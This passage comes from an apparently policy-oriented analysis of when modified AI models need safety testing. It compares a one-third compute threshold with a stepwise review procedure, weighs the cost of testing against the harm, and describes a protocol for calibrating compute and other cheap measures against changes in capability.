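| 6. Full evaluation | No | If hacking skills or bad conduct increase | Probably, because gains may extend to dangerous skills | Yes, mainly of propensity |
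| Provider under the one-third rule? | No | Probably not | No | No |

All four cases get the same result under the one-third rule, though the second is close enough to the threshold that errors in the compute estimates could change its result. The procedure distinguishes between them, and the two that most need a full evaluation have much lower compute ratios than the continued pretraining.

In other cases, the one-third rule can be stricter than the procedure. Suppose the software firm used 40% as much compute as the original training to train the model on more text of the same kind. The one-third rule would normally make the firm a provider. Under the procedure, it would have to document the training and run a short test, which would probably find little change. The firm would then need no further evaluation unless the law required it.

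### The cost of errors

How readily to test depends on what a mistake would cost. A test is worth running if

cost of the test < probability that it prevents the harm × size of the harm

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose that a short test costs $1,000 and a full evaluation $200,000, both invented figures. With $1 billion at stake, the short test is worth running if it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the harm, and the full evaluation if it has more than a one-in-5,000 chance. If the worst a customer-service model could do is cost its owner $10,000 in mistaken refunds, the short test is worth running only if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing that loss, and the full evaluation isn't worth running because it would cost more than the loss itself.

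This is why the original model's capability comes before any testing in the procedure, and why the same compute threshold can be too strict for one model and too lenient for another.

False alarms cause other problems. Williams and colleagues warn that there may not be enough qualified experts to produce good safety assessments if many more companies need them, so unnecessary evaluations could make the necessary ones worse. The industry response adds that requiring new paperwork for every minor fine-tune could discourage companies from making safety improvements. Misses are rarer, but they usually harm people other than those who saved money by skipping the test.

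A serious disadvantage of the procedure, compared with the one-third rule, is that steps 2 to 4 require judgement. Two reviewers could disagree about whether a dataset is dangerous, and a modifier could describe its data misleadingly. A company planning a training run would not know for certain what testing it would need. This uncertainty is tolerable when the result is a short test, but it would not be if the result were permanent legal duties.

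### Calibrating the cheap measures

The early steps would work better if somebody established how well each cheap measure predicts a change in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a protocol for doing this, one method of modification at a time:

1. Choose the measures that describe the modification, such as compute, amount of data or number of parameters changed.
2. Design experiments that vary these measures systematically.
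3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the distance between each model's capability profiles before and after modification.
5. If one measure, or a combination, predicts this distance well enough, convert the threshold for the distance into a threshold for that measure.

In their example, quantisation, a researcher would store the weights of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits, test every version, and see whether the number of bits predicts the change in profile. Nobody could test every kind of modification this way, so they suggest that regulators concentrate on the popular ones, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with LoRA, distillation and quantisation.

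Some published experiments cover parts of the protocol. Choi and colleagues varied the model and the amount of training data, but they measured accuracy on a single task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared several measures, but only as predictors of forgetting. Neither group measured capability profiles, so neither completed the protocol's last two steps.

A full calibration with five methods, six models and five sizes of modification would take 150 training runs, or 750 if each were run five times to allow for chance. This would be practical for small models and light fine-tuning, but hardly for leading models at ratios near one third, where the Commission's threshold lies. The protocol would also need tests for propensity.

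The result would probably be a different threshold for each method, and no useful threshold for some. A regulator might have to stop using compute as the measure for those methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value. Even a successful calibration could not produce a compute threshold by itself, because step 5 starts from a threshold for the change in behaviour. Policymakers would have to decide how much change is too much before anyone could translate that limit into FLOP.
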